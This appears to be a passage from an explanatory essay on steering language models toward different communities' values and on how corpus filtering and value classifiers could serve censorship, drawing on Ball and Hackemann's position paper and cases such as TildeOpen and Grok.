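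Adding a community later also requires training only one more small model. When the researchers added a model trained on descriptions of Asian or African cultures, the system's answers moved modestly closer to surveys from countries in that region. The distance fell by an average of 5.2 percent for Asia and 6.7 percent for Africa, while answers for other countries stayed about as good. The large model still has considerable influence over the final answers. Only about half of the small models' comments appeared in them, and about a third of the sentences contained something that none of the small models had written. Running several models for each answer takes more computation than running one, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a single small model to present several views.

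Auditing does the least harm because it leaves the corpus unchanged. Ceron and colleagues used their labels this way. A wrong label in an audit misinforms readers but doesn't remove anyone's text from the training data. When labels are as unreliable as those for self-direction, auditing is about as much as a developer can justify.

### Who gets to choose

In practice, a few companies decide which communities to include, and governments can compel their decisions. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods for making models safe are also tools for censorship, because nothing in the methods guarantees that they will be used for good aims. Filtering the pretraining corpus is the most expensive of these methods and has the deepest effect. Users can sometimes get around a chatbot's trained refusals, but a model can't discuss what it never learned unless someone supplies the information.

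China offers the clearest example. Its government requires filters, and Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. They mention Elon Musk's changes to Grok to show that a company's owner can impose political views without a government's help.

Better value labels would make this kind of control more precise. A censor who uses a keyword filter also removes a lot of loyal writing, whereas a good stance classifier would let the censor delete only the dissent. The same classifier would have let TildeOpen's developers remove Kremlin propaganda and keep the exiled journalists' writing, and any version that can do one of these jobs can also do the other.

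*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users the full one. This may be sensible for dangerous skills, but applying it to political views would let officials read arguments that citizens could not.

Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it. The second test is broad enough to cover much ordinary commercial secrecy, but it does capture an important difference. TildeOpen's developers published what they removed, and people who dislike the result can use another model, an option that people don't have if their government permits only approved models.

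They recommend opening training data to independent auditors, testing models for suppressed information, and keeping many competing models available. They also acknowledge that disclosure laws are little help when the state is the censor. Competition may not help much if most models end up with similar politics. Some people consider the whole worry exaggerated because a government that wants to control AI can ban foreign models. But a ban is visible, and hardly anyone would notice if a few thousand forums were missing from a corpus.

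A community that a classifier has mislabelled can object only if the developer publishes the labels. But a public list of forums that oppose conformity or tradition would also help a government find dissidents. For privacy reasons, Borenstein and colleagues did not label individual users and released labels only for whole communities. This protects members of large forums fairly well but does much less for members of small ones, where anybody can read the posts and see who wrote them.
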